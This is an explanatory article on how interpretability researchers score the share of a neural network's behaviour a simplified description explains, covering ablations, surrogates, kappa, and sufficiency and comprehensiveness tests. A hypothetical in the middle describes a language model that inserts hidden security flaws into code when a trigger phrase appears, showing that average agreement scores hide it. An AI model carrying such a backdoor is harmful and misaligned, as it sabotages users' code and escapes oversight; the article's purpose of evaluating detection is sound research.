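# Measuring How Much of a Neural Network's Behaviour a Simplified Description Explains

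## What a coverage score compares

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but reading them does not explain why the network refused one loan and approved another. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies this problem, therefore offer simplified descriptions, which are accounts of what the network does that are smaller or more readable than the network itself. They usually attach a number, such as "this explains 90% of the behaviour". A coverage score is any number that people read as the share of a network's behaviour or internal state that a description accounts for.

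Simplified descriptions come in five main kinds:

- A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that someone trains to imitate the network's outputs.
- A highlighted input marks the words or pixels that mattered for one prediction. In a film review, that might be just "dull" and "overlong".
- A circuit is a subset of the network's own components and connections that, so the claim goes, carries out a given task.
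- A sparse dictionary re-expresses the network's internal signals as a few features at a time, out of a long learned list.
- An English text states in words what some part of the network responds to, or why the network gave an answer.

Most coverage scores come from one formula, whether the simplified description is a decision tree or a paragraph of English.

### Losses, activations and ablations

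Most of the networks in this literature are language models. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss on a single token is 0.69 nats if p was 0.5 and 4.6 nats if p was 0.01.

Cross-entropy compares a model with a text, while the KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities. It is defined as KL(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when P and Q are identical and large when Q gives little probability to something likely under P. Suppose a network assigns 0.51 to "yes" and 0.49 to "no", while a surrogate assigns 0.99 and 0.01. Both favour "yes", but the KL divergence from network to surrogate is 1.57 nats.

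A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes at one layer and one position in the text. The activation at the word "Paris" might begin (0.2, −1.3, 0.7, ...) and have thousands of entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the most common kind of sparse dictionary, is a small second network trained to reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features. It might reconstruct the "Paris" activation as 4 times a direction that is active on cities plus 2 times one that is active on French things. The reconstruction error is the difference between the activation and this sum.

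*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a circuit. After the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small two-layer model, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) records at each position which token came just before. Another head uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier B, and copies it. The circuit consists of these two heads and the connection between them.

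Researchers test a claim like this by ablation, overwriting part of the network's internal signal and letting the rest of the network run. They differ over what to write in its place. Suppose a component outputs 3.0 on "The capital of France is", averages 2.4 over a test set, and outputs 1.1 on "The capital of Italy is". On the French prompt, zero ablation replaces the 3.0 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with 2.4, and resample ablation replaces it with 1.1, the value from the other prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component.

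### One formula and four choices

Most coverage scores have this form:

score = 1 − D(description) / D(baseline)

A coverage score compares how far a description is from the network, by some measure D, with how far a baseline is. The baseline is a deliberately poor stand-in for the network, such as a guess that ignores the input. A perfect description scores 1, one that does as well as the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. R² is a score of this kind, with a baseline that always guesses the average.

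The formula is not always visible. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores a circuit as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is average performance on a task, M is the whole network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Rearranged, this is 1 − (m(M) − m(C)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), so D is the performance lost. Simple agreement between a surrogate and the network fits too: D is the share of inputs on which they differ, and the baseline is an imaginary surrogate that is wrong every time, with D = 1.

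Some scores are exceptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores an English description of a neuron by having a simulator predict the neuron's activations from the text, then correlating the predictions with the true values. A simulator that always predicted exactly half the true value would get a perfect correlation. Some tests of highlighted inputs report the drop in confidence without dividing it by anything.

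Computing the formula requires choosing the inputs, the discrepancy D, the baseline, and a rule for combining cases. Each choice can change the result substantially.

**Inputs.** As Zhao (2026) puts it in *From Approximation to Emergence*, an explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a set of examples. An account of how a model copies names in one family of prompts does not explain how it answers factual questions or refuses unsafe requests. The test set also determines how much each kind of input counts. A kind of prompt that appears once in ten thousand examples gets a ten-thousandth of the weight in an average, however important it is.

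**Discrepancy.** The network in the earlier example puts 0.51 on "yes". The surrogate that puts 0.99 on "yes" picks the same answer, at a KL divergence of 1.57 nats. Another surrogate, with 0.49 on "yes" and 0.51 on "no", picks the opposite answer at a divergence of 0.0008 nats. The overconfident surrogate therefore scores better on matching answers but much worse on KL divergence. A difference in average loss is an even looser measure, because errors can cancel. If the network gives the correct tokens at two positions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the description gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the average losses are identical.

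**Baseline.** A description's coverage score depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose the description's average KL divergence from the network is 0.1 nats. If a baseline that spreads its probability evenly over all answers has a divergence of 1.0 nats, the description scores 90%. If a baseline that always repeats the network's average answer has a divergence of 0.2 nats, it scores 50%.

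This problem is worse for circuits, because the kind of ablation affects the circuit's performance as well as the baseline's. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept between 14% and 68% accuracy under mean ablation, while zero ablation brought the larger models close to total collapse. When the baseline is nearly as good as the network, the denominator is close to zero and small differences produce huge scores. Barez and colleagues warn about this for several common metrics. Scores can also exceed 1, which Zhao does not treat as a mistake because an intervention can overshoot the network's normal behaviour.

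A coverage score depends on how errors on different inputs are combined. Suppose the baseline is off by 10 on one input and by 1 on another, while the description is off by 0.5 and 0.9. Dividing the description's total error by the baseline's and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 1.4/11, or 87%. Scoring the inputs separately gives 95% and 10%, which average to 52.5%. A tester who cares about the worst case reports 10%. Dividing totals is the usual practice, and it favours descriptions that do well wherever the baseline does very badly.

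Real data show a milder version of the same thing. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) compares a fitted description with a network that scores three actions on a task called Default. The two sets of scores correlate at about 0.998 for "reduce" and "increase" but at 0.956 for "standard". A single agreement rate can hide this difference. The paper bases its guarantee about decisions on the largest score discrepancy at each input instead of a correlation.

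So "90% explained" has no meaning until someone states all four choices. A meaningful claim would be that, on 5,000 questions drawn from a named set, the description's average KL divergence from the network is a tenth of the average for a guess that ignores the question. A reader can check that claim and see what it leaves out.

These choices can change which description scores higher, as well as the scale of the scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break tests of highlighted inputs and importance scores into the comparisons a tester makes, the assessment of each comparison, and the rule for aggregating the assessments. They show that any two of three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to ambiguity in what an explanation claims, not to measurement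 error. A set of highlighted words could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to support it, and the explanation itself does not show which is meant.

Agreeing on a single standard would give testers reasons for making the four choices one way or another, but it would not remove those choices. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a good candidate, which counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. A tester still has to decide which inputs count as related and what counts as a correct prediction. The test also has a built-in baseline, which is the same observer without the explanation.

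### Outputs, internal state and computation

The formula also leaves open what D measures the distance to. It could be the network's outputs, its internal state (the activations), or its computation, meaning the steps by which one state produces the next and finally an answer. People easily confuse these three targets, partly because they use the word "faithful" for all of them.

A description can match a network's outputs without matching its computation. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activations of chosen hidden units with those from a different sequence, looking for the smallest set of units that made the network give that sequence's answer more than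 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. The description "it reports whether the count is odd" matches the outputs of all 30 networks perfectly but does not capture these differences.

They also built a more extreme pair, consisting of a recurrent network and a simple feed-forward chain that have identical input–output behaviour at a fixed delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two, no matter how many trials are run. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

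Matching the internal state does not establish a match in outputs either. For example, an activation might have two entries that vary independently, one taking the values 10 and −10 equally often and the other 1 and −1. Suppose the network's answer depends only on the sign of the small entry. A dictionary that rebuilds the large entry exactly and always puts 0 for the small one leaves an average squared error of 1 out of a total variance of 101, so it explains 99% of the variance but loses all the information that determines the answer. Zhao makes the general point that good reconstruction does not imply that the features explain any particular behaviour.

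An SAE also receives the activation as input, so reconstructing it accurately is no evidence of how earlier layers produced it or what later layers do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask more of an explanation than accurate reconstruction. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's activations.

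This test is much harder to pass by accident, but it still compares states on ordinary data. If two signals always rise and fall together in that data, a description can use the wrong one at every layer and still match every value. To catch the error, a tester has to change one signal without the other and check whether the description predicts what happens next. Many tests for circuits involve ablation for this reason.

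A description can also get part of the computation right without reproducing the network's outputs. A circuit that the network uses can still give the wrong answer when run alone, because other parts of the network contribute to the result or handle unusual cases.

### An example with a trigger

A made-up case helps compare the scores. A language model answers 100,000 programming requests. On 99,990 of them it writes sound code. The other 10 contain a trigger phrase, and on those it writes code with a hidden security flaw. A simplified description of the model correctly predicts its answer to every request without the phrase, but omits the trigger, so it wrongly predicts sound code for the other 10.

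The description agrees with the model on 99.99% of all the requests, and leaving out the phrase's effect may barely change an average loss. A tester who scored only the 10 requests with the phrase would report 0% agreement. The description also leaves out whatever parts of the network detect the phrase and change the answer.

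## Comparing the outputs of a surrogate and the network

Surrogate agreement, which most papers call fidelity, measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's on a chosen set of inputs. The formula depends on the kind of output:

- For labels, such as "approve" and "refuse", it is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same label.
- For numbers, such as a predicted price, it is usually R² = 1 − mean((f − g)²) / variance(f), where f is the network's output and g is the surrogate's.
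- For probabilities, it is the average KL divergence from the network to the surrogate.

A tester needs only the network's answers to compute these scores, so they can be used even when the network's owner keeps the weights private. The description being scored can be a decision tree or a paragraph of English that someone uses to make predictions. The scores also measure how well a description predicts what the network will do, which is what many users want from it.

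A tester can build a close surrogate of a model from its outputs alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model sent inputs to clinical risk models and built surrogates from the outputs, in runs with a median length of 16 minutes. The surrogates' log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted risk p, differed from the clinical models' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. A difference of 0.126 would change a predicted risk of 50% to about 53%.

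### Rare answers and chance agreement

The description in the trigger example has a surrogate agreement of 99.99%, but it misses the only behaviour of concern. A rule that always outputs "sound" would score the same.

Average KL divergence does little better. Suppose the model has a 0.99 probability of writing flawed code after the trigger phrase, and the description puts this probability at 0.001. The divergence is 6.8 nats on each of the 10 requests with the phrase. If the description matches the model exactly on every other request, the average over all the requests is 0.0007 nats.

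Less extreme imbalances also inflate agreement. Suppose a network refuses 50 of 1,000 loan applicants. A rule that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time. A decision tree that refuses 25 of those 50, plus 10 applicants the network approved, agrees with it 96.5% of the time. The scores are close, even though the tree contains a good deal of information about who gets refused and the rule has none.

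Cohen's kappa corrects for this by using chance agreement as the baseline:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement we would expect if the surrogate and the network assigned labels independently, each at its usual rates. The tree refuses 3.5% of applicants and the network 5%, so P_e is 0.035 × 0.05 + 0.965 × 0.95, or 0.9185. The tree's κ is 0.57. For the rule that approves everyone, P_e is 0.95 and κ is 0.

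A tester can also score each class separately. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, describes this option for imbalanced data, with the classes taken from either the true labels or the network's outputs. When the classes are taken from the network's outputs, the tree scores 98.9% on approvals and 50% on refusals.

Both corrections expose the missing trigger, but only if the model never writes flawed code for other reasons. Suppose it also does so on 1,000 difficult requests without the phrase, and the description correctly predicts all of those:

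| Score | Flaws only after the trigger | Flaws also on 1,000 other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.995 |
| Agreement on flawed code | 0% | 99.0% |
| Agreement on requests with the trigger | 0% | 0% |

The 10 triggered failures are hard to see among the 1,000 ordinary ones. Only the last row still shows the problem. To compute that row, a tester must already suspect the phrase and have a sample that contains it.

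### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate imitates the network on all its inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one input. Suppose a network outputs x² for inputs from −2 to 2. The best straight line over the whole range is flat and has an R² of 0. Between 0.9 and 1.1, the best line has a slope of 2 and an R² of 0.999. Between −1.1 and −0.9, the best line fits just as well but has a slope of −2. Each of these local surrogates is accurate in its own interval but would be badly misleading if used in the other.

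In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its agreement with the network, and the size of the region it covers. Shrinking the region allows closer agreement at the same complexity, or a simpler surrogate at the same agreement. They drew 2,000 points from circles of different sizes around one input to a small neural network, and fitted a logistic regression (a linear model for two classes) in each circle. Agreement rose as the circles shrank. The weight on one feature also changed from positive to negative, so the radius determined whether that feature appeared to count for or against the same prediction.

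They also point out that an accurate surrogate for a very small region would probably be of little use. A local agreement score therefore means little without the size of the region. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the tester defined the neighbourhood, what share of test cases have an acceptable local fit, and where the local and global surrogates disagree. It warns that a global surrogate can smooth away distinct regimes. Code written after a trigger phrase is one such regime, but local surrogates would also miss it unless the method for generating neighbours happened to insert the phrase.

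Some methods require the surrogate to equal the network on every input in the domain, which would avoid the problem in the trigger example. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that most common surrogates need to agree with the network only on a finite set of inputs. The trade-off with complexity may explain why, since a surrogate that matches a complicated network everywhere will usually be complicated too.

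The best-known local method is LIME. It generates variations on an input, gets the network's output for each, and fits a linear model with a few nonzero weights, counting the closer variations more heavily. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) tested whether a surrogate that agrees well with the network on average near an input also explains that input well. They trained neural networks on 16 tabular datasets and explained 10 inputs from each, using linear surrogates with five nonzero weights. For each input, they generated 5,000 neighbours by flipping each yes-or-no feature with a probability of about 0.27.

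One study measured two errors. Fidelity error is a quarter of the average squared gap between the surrogate and the network over the whole neighbourhood. Relevance error covers only neighbours that get the same surrogate score as the original input, and measures how far the network's output on them differs from its output on that input. Suppose an explanation attributes a loan approval to high income and low debt. If the network refuses 2% of the neighbours who share both, the relevance error is 0.02. A reader is likely to assume from the explanation that other applicants with high income and low debt would get the loan, and relevance error measures how far the network departs from that assumption.

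LIME often had a lower fidelity error than the researchers' own methods, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. On the Nomao dataset, LIME had a fidelity error of 0.190 and a relevance error of 0.405, compared with 0.227 and 0.225 for the researchers' exact method.

Koriche and colleagues attribute the reversal to requiring their surrogates to reproduce the network's output exactly at the input being explained. LIME has no such requirement and missed that output in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases it was off by more than 1, which is enough to put the input in the wrong class, since the two classes are −1 and +1. Even with 100,000 neighbours, LIME had a higher relevance error than their methods had with 100 on the four datasets where they varied the sample size.

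The constraint also guarantees that relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times fidelity error, where k is the number of nonzero weights and σ sets how tightly the neighbours cluster around the input. In the main experiment, with k = 5 and σ = 1, this factor was 4.79. LIME has no such guarantee, and on one dataset its relevance error was 5.22 times its fidelity error. The constrained methods were designed with relevance in mind, and results varied widely between inputs, but the difference is hard to dismiss because it was in the same direction on nearly every dataset.

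### What close agreement leaves out

Global surrogates have a similar weakness when the inputs change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the matching opening one. An attention head in its second layer does this by comparing a vector for the current position, called a query, with a vector for each earlier position, called a key.

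Their surrogates were copies of the network with this comparison simplified. In some, they projected the 32-dimensional queries and keys onto the few directions that captured most of the variation in 1,000 training strings. In others, they replaced each vector with the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres. (Replacement models built from transcoders, which imitate whole layers using sparse features, extend this idea to much more of the network.)

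With only four directions, the surrogate matched the network's predictions nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the network remained almost perfect but the surrogate deviated considerably from it, so anyone relying on the surrogate would have underestimated how well the network generalised. The simplified vectors preserved whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost finer information about depth, a loss that mattered little on familiar strings.

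Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, overstating how well the network generalised. It made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position, which requires no fitting to data. This version matched the network on new bracket patterns, but did slightly better than the network on strings with deeper nesting than any in training, where the network's accuracy was about 75%.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and compared predictions in cases where the original model was right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that helps copy names from earlier in the code. With that head simplified, the model's predictions matched the original's on 75% of repeated words in Java and as few as 61% in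 the other languages.

The gap did not appear with more deeply nested Java, or in a separate task in which the network had to combine a familiar verb with other words in new ways. The models were also tiny by current standards. The experiments therefore show that agreement on familiar inputs can fail to carry over to unfamiliar ones, but not how often this happens in large models.

Even on familiar inputs, the small part of a network's behaviour that a surrogate misses can be the most valuable part. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, an ordinary linear model 0.78, and the surrogate only 0.67.

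The surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model because it reproduced the network's errors along with its successes. This is not a flaw, since a description of the network should include its errors. The 8% of variance that the surrogate missed is more concerning, because it contains everything nonlinear about the network, including whatever makes the network better than a linear model.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. Agreement between the network and its linear surrogate was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10% of incomes. The surrogate predicted true prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range, but more accurately in the top 10%. The network had become less reliable in the top 10%, but the agreement score did not reflect this. In the bottom 10%, agreement fell to 0.29.

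### Open models in place of closed ones

Researchers outside the large AI companies often cannot inspect the models they care about most, so they study an open model and hope the findings carry over. The open model acts as a surrogate, although nobody trained it to imitate the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

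The main test compared pairs of models on 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage of text. It measured the log-odds each model gave to "true" over "false", and how much those log-odds changed when each sentence of the prompt was deleted in turn. That change was the sentence's attribution. Across pairs, the median squared correlation was 0.718 for the log-odds but 0.451 for the attributions. When single words were deleted instead, the correlation between attributions fell to 0.168. Randomness explains almost none of this disagreement, since even the noisiest pair could have reached 0.913.

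Models that gave similar predictions therefore often relied on different parts of the text. But the 0.718 may overstate how closely the predictions agreed. Two models that answer most questions correctly will both have high log-odds when the answer is true and low log-odds when it is false, and this alone produces a strong correlation. The medians for questions whose correct answer was "true" were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions, and for "false" they were 0.407 and 0.429. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the questions that both models got right, attributions agreed much more closely than predictions did (0.559 against 0.214 for "true", and 0.508 against 0.197 for "false").

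A high agreement score may reflect little more than two models being right about the same questions. If two models are each right 95% of the time and make errors independently, they are both right on about 90% of questions. This weakens the claim that models agree on answers but disagree on reasons. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a score called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracies alone would produce. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) uses CAPA for the same reason when comparing one model's answers in different languages. Equal accuracy doesn't establish agreement either. A bound in *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) shows that two models with 90% accuracy could both be right on as few as 80% of questions.

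An open model can still be a useful surrogate on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and checked whether the same sentence in the passage most influenced both models. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, the models matched 82% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance and 63% from picking a sentence by word overlap. On the other two-thirds, they matched 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions on which it was a good surrogate.

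The test can also miss the cases where closed models are most certain, because their interfaces return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. The log-odds are missing when "true" or "false" is not among them. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, a median of only 75% of the deletions had usable values for both models.

### Predicting from a model's own explanation

A written explanation can act as a surrogate if an observer uses it to predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports such a test on 18 language models. Each model answered two-choice questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a related question, both with and without the explanation. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions, and in most of the datasets the two questions in a pair differed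 in at most two features.

The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observers' accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, and the explanations raised accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Perfect scores were impossible because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers estimated that Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, could have scored at most 77.8%.

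Most of the gain did not depend on which model wrote the explanation the observers read. Replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer lowered the average score in every family, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by less for the others. So a model's own explanations do seem to contain some information that another model's explanations lack.

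The averages also obscure some serious failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. Explanations of answers to moral dilemmas averaged only 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes.

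Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a related test with human users as well as language models, and also found positive results. The evidence is less encouraging outside structured questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the prediction test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Five observer models predicted no better with explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one large, than from the transcript alone. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The paper suggests that the different tasks may explain the conflict with the earlier result. If so, self-explanations help predict regular decisions based on a few listed features, but not the odd behaviour that a safety tester most needs to predict.

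## Removing and keeping parts of the input

Testers evaluate a list of highlighted words by editing the input. They delete the highlighted words, or delete everything else, and measure how much the network's confidence in its answer changes. They use this method because a list of words makes no predictions to compare with the network's.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined the two standard scores. Let p(x) be the probability the network gives to its chosen answer on the full input x. Let p(r) be the probability of the same answer given only the highlighted words r, and p(x∖r) the probability given everything else. Then:

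- sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)
- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the network is nearly as confident when given only the highlighted words. It also has high comprehensiveness, because the network loses confidence when those words are removed. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures.

Suppose a network classifies "The film was dull and overlong" as negative with a probability of 0.95, and an explanation highlights "dull" and "overlong". Given only those two words, the network puts 0.97 on "negative", so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.97, or −0.02. (A score below zero means that the network is more confident with less text.) Given only "The film was and", it puts 0.50 on "negative", so comprehensiveness is 0.45. These probabilities are invented, as are the others in this table:

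| Highlighted | "Negative" from these words alone | "Negative" from the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull, overlong | 0.97 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| dull | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| overlong | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

### When either word is enough

Highlighting only "dull" gives perfect sufficiency and almost no comprehensiveness, because either "dull" or "overlong" is enough for the network to predict "negative". Replacing "dull" with a kinder word would therefore leave the prediction unchanged. A reader who saw only the sufficiency score would conclude that "dull" accounts for the prediction, and might expect the replacement to change it.

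A reader who saw only the comprehensiveness score would conclude that "dull" hardly matters. The test gives the same result for "overlong", so the reader could conclude that neither word matters, even though deleting both lowers the network's confidence from near certainty to about 50%.

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a Wikipedia comment that contained two personal attacks. A human annotator highlighted one but missed the other. The highlighted words scored 1.0 for sufficiency and 0.001 for comprehensiveness, where 1 is the best score on both tests.

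The opposite happens when a prediction depends on two words together. Suppose a network gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for "not funny", 0.50 for "not", 0.10 for "funny" and 0.50 for an empty input. Highlighting only "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.80, which is better than the 0.40 for highlighting both words. Its sufficiency is 0.40, which is worse than the 0 for both words. The incomplete explanation would therefore score better if comprehensiveness were the only measure, whereas the incomplete explanation in the film review passes when sufficiency is the only measure.

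Carton and colleagues distinguish these situations by dropping a growing random share of the highlighted words from the explanation and recomputing both scores. If the words are interchangeable, sufficiency worsens slowly, but comprehensiveness worsens quickly because some of the evidence is now among the unhighlighted words. If the words are informative only together, sufficiency worsens quickly and comprehensiveness slowly. If most of the words are irrelevant, both scores change slowly. In this test, human highlights for film reviews and personal attacks were largely interchangeable, while highlights for reading-comprehension questions that draw on several sentences mostly depended on one another.

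### Length and baselines

Highlighting the whole text gives perfect sufficiency and the comprehensiveness that comes from deleting every word, but it doesn't show which words mattered. Testers therefore have to control the length of the explanation. Many methods give each word an importance score rather than choosing a fixed set. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues highlight the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness at each length, and average the results. The averages measure how well a method ranks the words, rather than the quality of any single set a user might see.

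They also scored random rankings, which were needed to interpret the other scores. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. On a fact-checking dataset, random rankings and rankings based on the network's attention weights (the weight it gives to each position when combining information) both had a sufficiency of 0.122, so the attention rankings were no better than random on this measure, despite the low score.

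Raw scores also depend on how confident the network is with no text at all. In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, the network classified a friendly comment as "not an attack", which was also its answer to an empty input. An explanation that highlighted nothing therefore scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency. Their solution is to divide by the total confidence that the input adds. With p(∅) for the probability given an empty input, their formulas simplify to:

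- normalised sufficiency = 1 − (p(x) − p(r)) / (p(x) − p(∅))
- normalised comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x∖r)) / (p(x) − p(∅))

Higher is better for both normalised sufficiency and normalised comprehensiveness. Negative differences count as zero, and both scores stay between 0 and 1. Normalised sufficiency is the usual coverage formula with an empty input as the baseline. If p(∅) is 0.50 in the film example, highlighting "dull" scores 100% for normalised sufficiency and 2% for normalised comprehensiveness.

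Normalising makes scores unstable when the text adds little confidence. The friendly comment's text added only about 0.029, so an explanation that loses 0.01 would score 66% and one that loses 0.02 would score 31%, although a difference of 0.01 in confidence hardly matters.

Normalisation does not make scores comparable between datasets either. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, to classify Yelp reviews and then tested it on two sets of film reviews. The network was less accurate on the film reviews, but one explanation method's normalised comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.21 and 0.23. Random rankings rose from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. The method scored 0.04 above random on all three datasets, so its higher scores on the film reviews did not reflect better explanations.

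### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting words from a review can leave text that no one would write, such as "The film was and". A network trained on real reviews has had no chance to learn a sensible response to such text, so its confidence might fall because the evidence is gone or because the input is strange. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made this objection to tests that delete parts of images. Testers who ablate internal components face the same problem.

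In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) say the objection needs a stronger argument. For one trained network, they have no doubt that removing the words caused the drop, but they are concerned about why the network gives that particular output on the shortened text.

One example is a network trained to classify single words as positive or negative. The tester replaces the word with a mask token, so every word becomes the same input, which never appeared in training. The network's output on that input depends largely on its random initial weights and the training settings. The resulting score therefore partly reflects accidents of training, but readers will take it as information about what the network learned from data.

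The way the tester removes words also affects the measured accuracy. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies of each of two language models on two datasets, removed the same random words in five ways, and measured accuracy. On film-review sentences, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate when they replaced the removed words with vectors of zeros than when they used the mask token. The same words were missing in both cases, so the gap can only come from how the network handled the two replacements.

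### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train the network on shortened inputs as well. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with most of its words removed at random and its label unchanged. The networks were then up to 22.9 points more accurate on shortened inputs, and the differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared.

Comprehensiveness usually fell too. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, it fell from 72.8 to 47.8 on a 100-point scale for explanations from the researchers' best search method. This suggests that much of the original score came from the network's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar text.

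The method doubles the number of inputs in each training batch and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. It also has to be applied during training, which is a bigger drawback for an auditor. An auditor who receives a finished network can train a new version on masked inputs, but the scores will apply to the new version.

Soft masking removes words only partly and leaves the network unchanged. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set some entries of each word's vector to zero, according to the word's importance. If "dull" has an importance of 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps each entry of its vector with a probability of 0.8, and the comprehensiveness test with a probability of 0.2. *ReAGent* (2024) applies the same formulas as before, with the partly masked input in place of the shortened one, and normalises the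 results.

Zhao and Aletras report that the soft scores favoured more faithful explanations more consistently than the original scores. The soft scores also use the sizes of the importance values, not just their order, so an explanation method's results depend on how the tester converts its values into probabilities. Soft scoring reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but doesn't remove it, because a vector with a random fifth of its entries missing is also unlike anything in ordinary training data.

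Researchers still use both hard and soft scores. *Noiser* (2025) uses soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness to compare explanations of large language models. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reports hard and soft scores for five language models, partly on pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. All six explanation methods tested could score significantly differently on the male and female versions, a difference that an average over all sentences would hide.

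The remedy that requires the most computation is to train new networks on the altered inputs. In ROAR (remove and retrain), a method by Hooker and colleagues, the tester ranks the pixels of every image with an explanation method, replaces the top-ranked ones with a constant value throughout the training and test sets, and trains a network from scratch on the result. If the new network is much less accurate, the explanation method must have found pixels that carried information about the right answer.

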